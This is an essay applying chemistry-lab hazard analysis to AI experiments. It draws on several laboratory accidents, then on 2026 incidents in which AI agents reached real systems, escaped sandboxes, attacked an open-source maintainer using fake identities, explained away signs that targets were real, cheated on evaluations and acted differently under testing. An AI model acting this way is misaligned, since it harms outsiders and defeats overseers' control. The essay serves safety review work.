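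Nobody documented a risk analysis for the tank. The PI and Ekins-Coward discussed the experiments every week, and they assumed the process was safe because they kept the pressure well below the tank's limit. The low pressure protected them against bursting the tank by overfilling it, but not against igniting the gas. The manufacturer's instructions said the tank was only for dry air and warned against storing flammable gases in it. A technician who replaced leaking seals assumed the tank would hold air, and told the investigators he would not have worked on it if he had known about the hydrogen.

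Ekins-Coward had asked some of the right questions soon after she arrived from Britain, where researchers routinely write risk assessments for hazardous substances. In notes for a meeting on 21 October 2015, she mentioned papers that recommended keeping oxygen below about 4 to 7% to avoid an explosion. The tank eventually held 20 to 38%. She asked whether it would be "safe to scale up" if the group exceeded the recommended limit on a small scale, whether she needed a flameproof lab coat, and whether she should write her own risk assessments. The investigators found no answers to these questions, and no further safety concerns in her later meeting notes or notebooks.

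A safety inspector visited the laboratory in January 2016, when the tank was already there, and noted only documentation problems. The inspector's checklist covered chemical storage, waste, gas cylinders, fume hoods and training records. It had two questions about storing gas cylinders and none about using them.

The clearest warning came the day before the explosion. Ekins-Coward pressed the button on the small vessel's gauge and heard a cracking sound. She opened the vessel and found singed and cracked petri dishes. She reported this to her PI, who strongly advised her not to use the vessel again. But nobody stopped work on the tank, which had the same model of gauge and held a similar mixture of gases. She had also told the PI weeks earlier that the tank and the vessel had given her electric shocks. People don't seem to have followed the advice about the small vessel for long, because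 investigators later found it in an incubator, under pressure and full of bacterial cultures.

The investigators concluded that static electricity had probably ignited the gas when Ekins-Coward touched the gauge. The Honolulu Fire Department had blamed the gauge itself, but tests on an identical one did not reproduce a stray current. Whatever the ignition source, the investigators considered it essential not to store a hydrogen mixture in the explosive range at all, because it takes so little energy to ignite. Protective equipment would not have prevented injuries as severe as hers.

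In the second part of its report, the UC Center for Laboratory Safety said it was particularly significant that there was no formal procedure for assessing the risk of work with explosive gases. It recommended training in hazard recognition, written reviews of changes, and a rule that anyone, including an undergraduate, could stop work after a near miss. It also recommended the American Chemical Society's guide, which had been available in final form for ten months and as a draft for two and a half years.

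The explosion is weak evidence about whether the guide's methods work, because there is no sign that anyone in the laboratory used them. It does show that publishing a guide is not enough to prevent accidents. As at UCLA, the danger was already in print, both in the tank's instructions and in papers that Ekins-Coward had read, and as at Texas Tech, nobody worked out what would happen at the new scale. A team that asked "What if the gas ignites?" could have seen the problem without an expert. Another postdoctoral researcher in the same room was already using a safer method, feeding a culture from separate cylinders.

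Hawaii's safety office also reported to the senior official for research, an arrangement that Texas Tech adopted only after its own accident. The investigators praised this arrangement, but only two of the office's staff directly supported research, on a campus with more than 300 PIs. Neither of the project's two funders had asked for a risk analysis. One of them, the US Office of Naval Research, had safety rules for explosives that covered hydrogen and oxygen as liquids but not as gases.

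Hawaii's workplace safety agency found 15 violations and proposed fines of $115,500, according to Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast*. The agency later reduced the fines to $69,300. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the university agreed in 2024 to pay Ekins-Coward $6.7 million.

### When hazard analysis becomes paperwork

Critics argue that formal safety programmes produce documents for inspectors and do little for the people doing experiments. Hawaii's chemical hygiene plan, for example, was mostly compliance documents, with 24 pages of exposure limits and little practical advice. The printed copy in the laboratory dated from 2003. A four-sentence hydrogen procedure that the investigators read on campus prohibited flames in the room but didn't mention static electricity.

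Inspections can have the same weakness. The Synergist (2020) criticizes safety offices for collecting "mountains of data" from inspections without always using it to change laboratory practice. It also says researchers usually change procedures "on the fly". At one engineering college described in ASEE Prism, many professors worried that safety staff would shut down their laboratories. Researchers with this fear have a reason to show an inspector a tidy form and keep quiet about an experiment that worries them. Even at UCLA, a graduate student told Beck that the most senior members of a laboratory often answered the inspector's questions, which could leave the others knowing less.

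If the Hawaii laboratory had only been required to fill out a form, it might have passed by writing "tank rated to 140 psi, maximum pressure 117 psi", and both numbers would have been correct. More forms would not have helped unless somebody had thought about ignition.

Supporters of hazard analysis reply that it works when researchers treat it as part of planning the experiment. Gibson and colleagues consider it essential to involve researchers in making safety policy. They say that UCLA's safety staff and researchers initially mistrusted each other because neither group understood the other's work. As inspectors left, the safety office hired replacements with research backgrounds, including several with doctorates in chemistry and other sciences. In Hawaii, the investigators thought the inspector might have learned about the mixed gases by talking to the researchers. Some inspectors there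 visited laboratories when nobody was in.

This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Ménard and Trant describe several programmes that gave researchers a larger role, including one where a group's members inspected their own laboratory twice a day. They criticise studies of such programmes for lacking control groups, introducing several changes at once and not counting accidents. In one study that tested particular training sessions, undergraduates reported knowing more about safety and having better attitudes towards it, but they didn't behave more safely.

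The Hawaii accident also shows the limits of leaving safety to the researchers. Ekins-Coward wanted to assess the risks and asked how to do it. Her PI had asked about safety when he interviewed her, which the investigators took as a sign of genuine interest. Both of them reviewed the work every week, so they were paying attention to safety themselves. But they had nobody outside the project to read the plan and insist on an answer about ignition before they filled the tank.

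### Where the "10 to 50 times" claim comes from

Writers on laboratory safety often say that universities have 10 to 50 times as many accidents as industry. If that were true, it would be a strong reason to copy industrial methods. The claim goes back to James Kaufman, president of the Laboratory Safety Institute, whom *Nature* quoted in June 2006. Shepard (2006), in *New article about the chemical explosion in France*, summarised the *Nature* article for an email list of chemical safety specialists. In the sentence Shepard quotes, Kaufman presents the figure as a finding comparing accident rates at universities and in the chemical industry. The quotation contains no counts of accidents or hours worked, and no definition of an accident.

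Kaufman later referred to surveys in Scientific American's *Danger in School Labs*, which also notes that no hard numbers exist because nobody tracks laboratory accidents as a separate category. Other safety specialists disagreed with him from the start. The Sceptical Chymist's *The safety dance* reports that many of the safety officers interviewed for the same *Nature* article thought people exaggerated the dangers of chemistry.

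As people have repeated the claim, they have attributed it to more authoritative sources. An article from the University of Waterloo states it as fact and cites *Nature*. In February 2026, Buntz attributed it to the CSB's report on Texas Tech, but Kaufman had made the claim five years before that report.

A similar claim is that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. Lab Manager quotes it from a letter by executives at Dow, Corning and DuPont, who called the facts "unequivocal" and cited OSHA statistics as their source. Dennis Nolan, a safety official at the University of Texas at Austin, looked for those statistics for a dissertation but could not find them. Tung (2015), in *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference*, traced the claim to the letter and suspected that no accurate data existed.

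Official injury and illness rates are higher in chemical manufacturing than in education, but they don't show whether academic laboratories are safer than industrial ones. Ashbrook (2014), in *Historical chemical safety quote?*, cited government figures of 1.4 cases per 100 full-time workers in chemical manufacturing and 0.8 in educational services. The first category includes everyone who works in a plant, and the second includes people who never enter a laboratory. Nolan noted that such statistics also leave out students and most public university laboratories. Ashbrook, who directed research safety at the University of Illinois, concluded that nobody had produced a valid comparison.

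University laboratories may well be more dangerous than industrial ones. Academic researchers reported worse safety habits in Schröder's survey, and many of them are students doing a procedure for the first time. But there is no good basis for saying that university laboratories are 10, 11 or 50 times more dangerous.

### Missing accidents and missing people

An accident rate is a number of accidents divided by a number of people or hours worked. For university laboratories, both numbers are poor.

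Ménard and Trant cite a CSB count of 120 university laboratory accidents since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths. The CSB had already counted 120 by 2011, so this is probably the same total and covers only about ten years. The agency has since posted incident data up to July 2018 on its *Laboratory Safety* page. Ménard and Trant point out that the count of 120 includes only accidents serious enough that universities had to report them. A near miss like the one in Hawaii would not usually appear.

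Even serious accidents can go unreported. UCLA failed to tell Cal/OSHA about the two accidents that injured Graf and Chung before Sangji's death. Accidents also go unreported within laboratories. Ménard and Trant cite studies in which 25 to 38% of participants had been in an accident or suffered an injury that nobody reported to the supervisor. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* gives the same percentages, but as a share of only those people who had been in an accident. It also attributes them to a survey of 2,400 scientists, although Ménard and Trant take them from other studies.

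The number of people at risk is just as uncertain. UCLA's hazard assessments listed 4,326 laboratory researchers in 2012, but 7,356 people completed the required laboratory safety course that year. Ten injuries would be a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 people by the first count and 1.4 by the second. UCLA had put years of work into its records by then, so other universities' figures may be less reliable.

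A good safety programme can also make the accident figures look worse. Suppose a university has 40 accidents a year and people report half of them, so it records 20. If a new programme reduces accidents to 30 and persuades people to report 80% of them, the university records 24, a fifth more than before, even though its laboratories have become safer.

Serious accidents are also too rare for one university to learn much from its own record. If a university averages five a year and they happen independently, it will have two or fewer in about one year in eight by chance. A safety office that had just introduced hazard analysis could easily take credit for such a year. Hendershot, whom Ménard and Trant quote, similarly warns that a few thousand hours of personal experience prove nothing when the process industries have a few deaths in hundreds of millions of hours.

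Accident investigations cannot show whether hazard analysis has made laboratories safer. Undark concludes that better training, hazard analysis and safety practices could have prevented every injury and death that investigators had studied. That may be right, but investigators rarely examine laboratories where nothing went wrong. Some of those laboratories probably do no hazard analysis either, and some accidents may have happened despite a careful analysis.

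Ménard and Trant found only one study that used proper epidemiological methods across several institutions. It covered 574 accidents at 13 Colorado institutions between 1966 and 1984, only 13% of them in research laboratories, and nobody has repeated it. A group of universities could do better by agreeing on what counts as an accident or near miss, recording the hours people spend in laboratories, and introducing hazard analysis in different departments at different times. Departments that had not yet introduced it would provide the comparison that UCLA lacked. Near misses would be especially useful because they are far more common than serious injuries, as long as introducing hazard analysis didn't change how readily people reported them.

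## What counts as a hazard in an AI experiment

Hazard analysis can help AI researchers only if they can identify hazards before an experiment begins. An AI experiment is a training run, modification or test of an AI model that somebody carries out for research. At least four features of an AI experiment could count as hazards under the American Chemical Society's definition, which covers substances, conditions and activities:

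- a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems;
- access to real systems, such as the internet or a company's servers;
- dangerous data or outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon;
- an accidental change in the model's behaviour during training.

The definition fits some of these better than others. Internet access is a condition, like high pressure, and training is an activity, like scaling up a reaction. A capability resembles a property of a substance, such as benzene's flammability, except that it can change whenever somebody trains the model, so an analysis of last month's version may be out of date. The hazards also depend on one another. A model that is good at hacking can do little damage from an isolated computer, and internet access matters much less for a model that can only sort photographs.

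### What researchers can know before the run

A chemist can look up the flammability of a common reagent, but AI researchers can't test a model for dangerous capabilities before they train it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI reached that view on 7 August and then began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. The company was like a chemist who makes a new compound and then finds out how sensitive it is.

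Access to real systems should be easier to check, but people may not check it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but an outside organisation had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts only on 23 July. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude internet access.

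Even a careful check can miss a way out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. A sandbox that contains one model may therefore fail to contain another that is better at hacking.

Researchers often know which data or outputs are dangerous and filter them, but they may not know that the filter is off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's safeguards from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on its models. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody could see what the filters would have caught. Most of the conversations were presumably harmless, but checking the filter before the work started would have taken little effort.

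An accidental change in behaviour is the hardest of the four to foresee, because it doesn't exist until somebody trains the model.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues took a model they normally used to design drugs and changed its scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says the run took less than six hours. The model produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers made none of them. They published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details. They acknowledged that they had not previously thought about how someone could misuse their work.

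Urbina's group could have recognized the hazard before the run, at any time since they began using the model, because anyone who can tell a program to avoid toxic molecules can also tell it to look for them. The case therefore resembles the UCLA fire more than the Texas Tech explosion, although the group had no supplier's bulletin to warn them. They had to think of the hazard themselves, and their attention was on making drugs safe.

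According to the review, the demonstration established how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not whether any particular one of the 40,000 candidates is as poisonous as predicted. Someone would still have to make the molecule, which is dangerous and can be difficult. But the file of possible poisons was itself a hazard created by the experiment, and anyone doing a hazard analysis would have had to decide who could see it and whether to keep it.

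Some researchers now address misuse explicitly. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 paper on generating drug-like molecules, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds and adds mandatory filters for predicted toxicity. The filters are sensible, but they rely on toxicity predictions, which Urbina's group used to find toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The filters therefore protect against accidents much better than against someone who can edit the code.

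### Insecure code and a general change in behaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) gave several language models further training (fine-tuning) on a narrow task. The examples showed an assistant writing code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. Afterwards the models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and produced toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

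The controls matter most for hazard analysis. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code in an educational context. A reviewer who inspected only the code therefore could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one. The danger depended on the combination of the code and the request, so it is hard to call it a property of the data in the way that flammability is a property of benzene.

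Later studies disagree about when the effect appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The correlation between size and severity was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation. But Betley's Qwen model showed the effect with only 32 billion parameters, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. Some of these disagreements may come from how each group measured misalignment. Someone reviewing a proposed experiment therefore can't rule out the hazard from the model's size or the subject of its training data alone.

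Researchers can't yet rely on theory either, because it is still an open question why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three kinds of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful "persona" that the model already contains, the model may respond to the intentions the data imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself.

AI researchers do have some warning signs and controls. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it would score on particular alignment questions afterwards. This is the closest equivalent so far to testing a reagent before using it, though the predictor presumably has to learn from already fine-tuned models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the intended task before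 they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Training more slowly removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Both controls are easy to apply, but a researcher has to suspect a problem to think of using them.

Before 2025, a researcher fine-tuning a model on flawed code had little reason to expect this. The hazard is now documented, but researchers have to read the literature to learn of it. Anthropic used that kind of knowledge when it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. An environment is a task together with the system that scores it, and these allowed the model to score well by cheating. Anthropic expected trouble, so it had another language model simulate the results of every action the trained model took with its tools. In these simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations'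 infrastructure, without affecting any real systems. It was also willing to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Simulation doesn't protect against that hazard, because someone could still use the advice outside the test.

### Who gets hurt, and how fast

The accidents at UCLA, Texas Tech and Hawaii all injured the person doing the experiment, but the people most at risk from an AI experiment are usually somewhere else. When Claude entered real systems, their owners had no part in the test. AI researchers therefore have less personal reason to be careful than a chemist handling explosives, and they can't give protective equipment to the people they might harm. The risk to outsiders is a reason for more review. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, required committee approval for research on human subjects but not for work on explosives, which mainly endangered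 the researchers.

Speed is a more practical difficulty. Sangji apparently ran her reaction twice in 11 weeks, whereas organisations sometimes run an AI evaluation thousands of times. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could earn by cheating. Nobody could hold a what-if meeting about each environment. Automated review helps, but Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

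One analysis can cover many runs, just as a chemist's analysis can allow a range of solvents and temperatures. Software can check a network setting before every run. Some AI experiments are also much easier to undo than chemistry experiments, which can cause permanent injuries like the one to Brown's hand. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating while training a model called Mythos Preview, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Going back to an earlier copy is not enough, however, once a model has acted on somebody else's computer or a dangerous file has been copied outside the lab.

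### Small trials and missing data sheets

The Texas Tech students assumed that 10 grams of their compound would behave like the small wet samples they had tested. AI researchers could make the same mistake by training a small model on a dataset, finding no misalignment, and then training a much larger model on the same data.

OpenAI seems to recognise the problem. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, mentions "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to rigorous safety arguments. Yet in August the company was holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The two positions are compatible because a failed small trial is a good reason to stop, even though a successful one is only a weak reason to continue. Unlike chemists during a detonation, AI researchers can also examine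 saved copies of a model partway through a long run.

AI is furthest behind chemistry in reference data. Chemists have safety data sheets, exposure limits and bulletins such as AL-134, but AI researchers have no comparable sheet for what a new dataset will do to a new model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* makes a start by measuring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning and pairing each harmful dataset with a harmless one. Such results could grow into a reference table, but it would not cover new models. AI researchers therefore nearly always lack reference data on accidental changes in behaviour, as the Texas Tech students did for their new explosive.

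### Do these differences defeat the comparison?

Hazard analysis begins with a list of hazards, and for the most part nobody knows how to list accidental changes in a model's behaviour, which are among the most worrying hazards in AI. But much of what went wrong in 2026 was more ordinary, such as an open internet connection or a setting that switched off filters, and somebody could have found these problems by looking. Anthropic doesn't think they fully explain what went wrong, because Claude also took harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. Closing the connection would not have corrected that behaviour, but it would have protected the outside systems from it.

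The harder objection is that an AI model can work around its controls. Unlike a solvent in a fume hood, a capable model may find a flaw in its sandbox. It may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a good result can mislead. Developers respond by using the models themselves to test the controls. Anthropic wants outside evaluators, before they start, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a good test, but the result applies only to the model tested. A stronger model needs a new test, just as a larger batch of explosive needs a new hazard analysis.

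Other people want AI companies to borrow from much stricter industries than academic chemistry. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used to argue in a structured way that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. These industries are probably the right model for the largest training runs, where the stakes may justify months of work. Research chemistry seems closer to everyday AI experiments, because AI researchers, like chemists, change what they are doing from week to week, while a nuclear plant runs the same process for years.

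### Review before release

AI companies published rules for releasing models before they published rules for experimenting on them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, but requires them during development only if the capability is "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that outsiders use, but covers internal models only in some cases.

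A review before release comes too late for many experiments. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. A release review can also miss problems that longer use reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. OpenAI staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access.

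### Review before an experiment

By late 2026, both companies had also described checks on the experiments themselves, though mostly after something had gone wrong. Anthropic reviews its training environments automatically before and during a run. After the April freeze, it required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before reuse. After the July incidents, it paused its hacking tests and some higher-risk training. It now asks outside evaluators to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox has no unintended connection, to state in the prompt what the model may and may not do, and to confirm that the task is solvable. Checking solvability is useful hazard analysis because a model that can't complete a task legitimately will often look for another way.

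OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each kind separately before letting it resume. In its September guidelines, the company says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, someone outside the team that wrote the safety argument must write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

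These rules address several weaknesses of the chemistry laboratories. The dissenting reviewer is the outside reader that Ekins-Coward lacked in Hawaii, and the veto is a power that Texas Tech's safety office never had. But OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them on 28 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) later reported that the company was at the time in the middle of an 11-day pause in training and testing its most capable models, because a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

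In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. That review is useful, but a model may go through a great many experiments during the research stage, and the review doesn't examine each one.

These accounts all come from the companies and focus on the most capable models and the largest runs. A short fine-tuning run on an already available model, like Betley's, would not need a safety argument under OpenAI's September guidelines. The person planning such a run has to decide what to check, as Sangji did.

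## Step-by-step and what-if review of an AI experiment

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, ran a hacking test that went wrong. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI has described the set-up in enough detail to show what a job hazard analysis or a HazOp would have found.

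### The July 2026 test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own, had to solve a hacking challenge on the network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Both choices were deliberate and common in the field, because the aim was to measure the most a model could do.

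In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were no such cases in the 44 runs of the other five models. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

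The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff ended every run within an hour.

### A table for the test

A job hazard analysis of the test might have looked like this. It leaves out the risk column, since nobody had good grounds for filling it in:

| Step | Hazards | Controls AISI had | Controls a review could have added |
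|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | The prompt doesn't rule out real targets, or makes the task look impossible | A named task on a simulated network | State what is off limits; check that the task has a legitimate solution |
| Set access | The agent reaches people outside the test | A sandbox around AISI's own systems | Allow only the downloads the task needs |
| Switch off safeguards | Nothing blocks an attack on a real target | None | Keep filters off only while network limits are on |
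| Run | The agent tries routes nobody planned | Separate virtual machines | Do a few runs first and read the transcripts |
| Monitor | Nobody notices until afterwards | General security monitoring | Software that watches each run and can block an action |
| Stop | The agent's accounts and code stay online | Staff who could end all runs | A rehearsed shutdown; a list of people to notify |

The most useful part of the exercise is probably the American Chemical Society's advice to name who or what is exposed to each hazard. AISI's sandbox isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, and it worked, since no agent tried to break out. But it did not protect a software maintainer whom the agents could reach through an open connection. If someone had written "anybody on the internet" in the row on access, the lack of a control to protect those people would have been hard to miss.

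The table is weaker at catching hazards that come from combinations. There were good reasons to allow internet access and to switch off the filters, but doing both at once was dangerous. A reviewer can miss this because each row can look acceptable on its own. In chemistry, structured development of SOPs includes questions about combinations of hazards, and a table for an AI experiment needs a row for them too.

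Of the added controls, restricting the network is much stronger than telling the agent what is off limits. The instruction is an administrative control, while the restriction is an engineering control that works whatever the agent does. AISI later measured how much an instruction helps in simulations with another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model attacked projects outside its task in 60 of 499 samples when the researchers didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it.

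That is a big improvement for one sentence in a prompt. But if each run independently had a 0.4% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one in 122 runs would be:

1 − 0.996¹²² ≈ 39%

An instruction is therefore worth including, but not enough to rely on. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) likewise warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

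The row on running the test has a similar weakness if it relies on the agent to ask before doing anything doubtful. Socket reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to ask permission 81% of the time in scenarios AISI chose because they were likely to tempt the model. It went ahead 27% of the time although it had received only automated messages. Texas Tech's PIs also relied on students to ask, but a student could have found a PI to answer.

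### Guide words for the same test

A HazOp team would have paired guide words with the settings of the test instead of going through its steps:

| Guide word | What if? | Answer | Knowable beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | The agent uses the internet for more than downloads | It can reach real people and projects | Yes |
| No | No filter or monitor blocks a harmful action | Only the target can stop it | Yes |
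| Other than | The agent attacks a real target instead of the simulated one | Strangers could be harmed | The possibility, yes; the frequency, no |
| Part of | The prompt leaves out something the agent needs | The agent looks for a way round | The error, yes; the response, only partly |
| As well as | Other agents are working on the same task | One can leave material online for the next | The shared connection, yes; the cooperation, probably not |

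**More access.** A team reviewing this experiment needed to ask whether the agents had more access than the task required. If it had asked only whether they had more than intended, it would have found no problem, because AISI had planned to give them internet access, just as the Texas Tech students had planned to make 10 grams.

In other tests, agents actually had more access than anyone intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, to the three in which a misconfigured test left Claude connected to the internet. The same outside partner built all four tests, and trying to open a website from inside the test environment could have revealed the error.

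AISI's hardest test produced another example in December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that had no planted way in. AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. This affected the result, making it harder to say how well the models would have done without the extra access. Similarly, an unnoticed impurity in a chemistry experiment can spoil a measurement as well as cause an accident.

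The filters were off and no monitor had been built for the test, so the main thing preventing an attack on an outsider was the model's training to behave well. AISI says it had not been clear that such models needed explicit instructions to leave other people alone. A HazOp team should have treated the training as an untested control, like the hexane at Texas Tech.

**A real target.** A team could have tested this control in the wrong way, by asking the model about the attack instead of letting it continue the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July run for AISI from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and simulated the results of everything the model then did. When they asked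 it directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A reviewer who had only asked Mythos 5 whether attacking a real maintainer was wrong might therefore have received a correct and reassuring answer. The Texas Tech students made a similar mistake when they struck a small wet sample with a hammer and then ground a large one with a pestle. A test of a control has to resemble the conditions in which people will rely on it.

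Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured continuing the attack. They attribute this to a bias towards completing the task, but acknowledge that the evidence is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

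In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent unless it exceeded the scope. Checking the prompt beforehand could have caught the error, but would not have prevented every case, because some agents exceeded the scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

### What AISI knew on 24 July

The day before the trouble began, a reviewer could have seen from the test's settings that the connection was open, the filters were off and nobody had built a monitor for the test. There were also warnings about the models. On 21 July, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. The same day, OpenAI disclosed a security incident that AISI later compared to its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

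Cheating on a test is still very different from deceiving a stranger, and AISI writes that it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. Neither a table nor a guide word could have supplied the figure of 9 runs in 43, but the institute didn't need that figure to restrict the network. It reported in August that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a reviewer could have asked why this test was different. Similarly, at UCLA the better method was already described in a bulletin that came with the bottle.

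Most reviewers from the field would probably have approved AISI's set-up because it was normal, which is a reason to include someone from outside the field, such as a network engineer who would find an unrestricted connection odd. AISI's own explanation is mostly about change control. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In chemical terms, it had scaled up without checking the new quantity against the old analysis. The hazard could grow even if the network settings stayed the same, because the model had changed.

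Later experiments give reviewers more evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less.

These rates are a start towards a data sheet, but low rates are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but according to its written reasoning, this was mainly because of practical obstacles. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, since it concluded in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results. A reviewer should still treat a high rate as a reason for stronger controls, but should not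 relax controls because of a low one.

### "Reverse": a flipped reward in 2019

The classic AI example for the guide word "reverse" is now old. OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, to write text that people preferred. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) describe the error in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The training was meant to maximise:

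r − βK

Here *r* is a score that predicts how much people will like the text, *K* measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets how much that matters. The second term keeps the text fluent. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Usually that would have produced gibberish, but the bug also changed the sign of the penalty, so the model in effect maximised:

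−r − βK

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would hate. The researchers had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished.

A HazOp team that paired "reverse" with "reward" would have had to consider this failure. An easy check is to give the program one good text and one terrible one before training starts and see which scores higher. The check has to come after the last change to the code, because a review of the original design would have found nothing wrong. For the run itself, Ziegler and colleagues suggested a control modelled on the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. The raters were seeing the output, so with such a control one of them could have stopped the training while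 the researchers slept.

### Studies of industrial methods for AI

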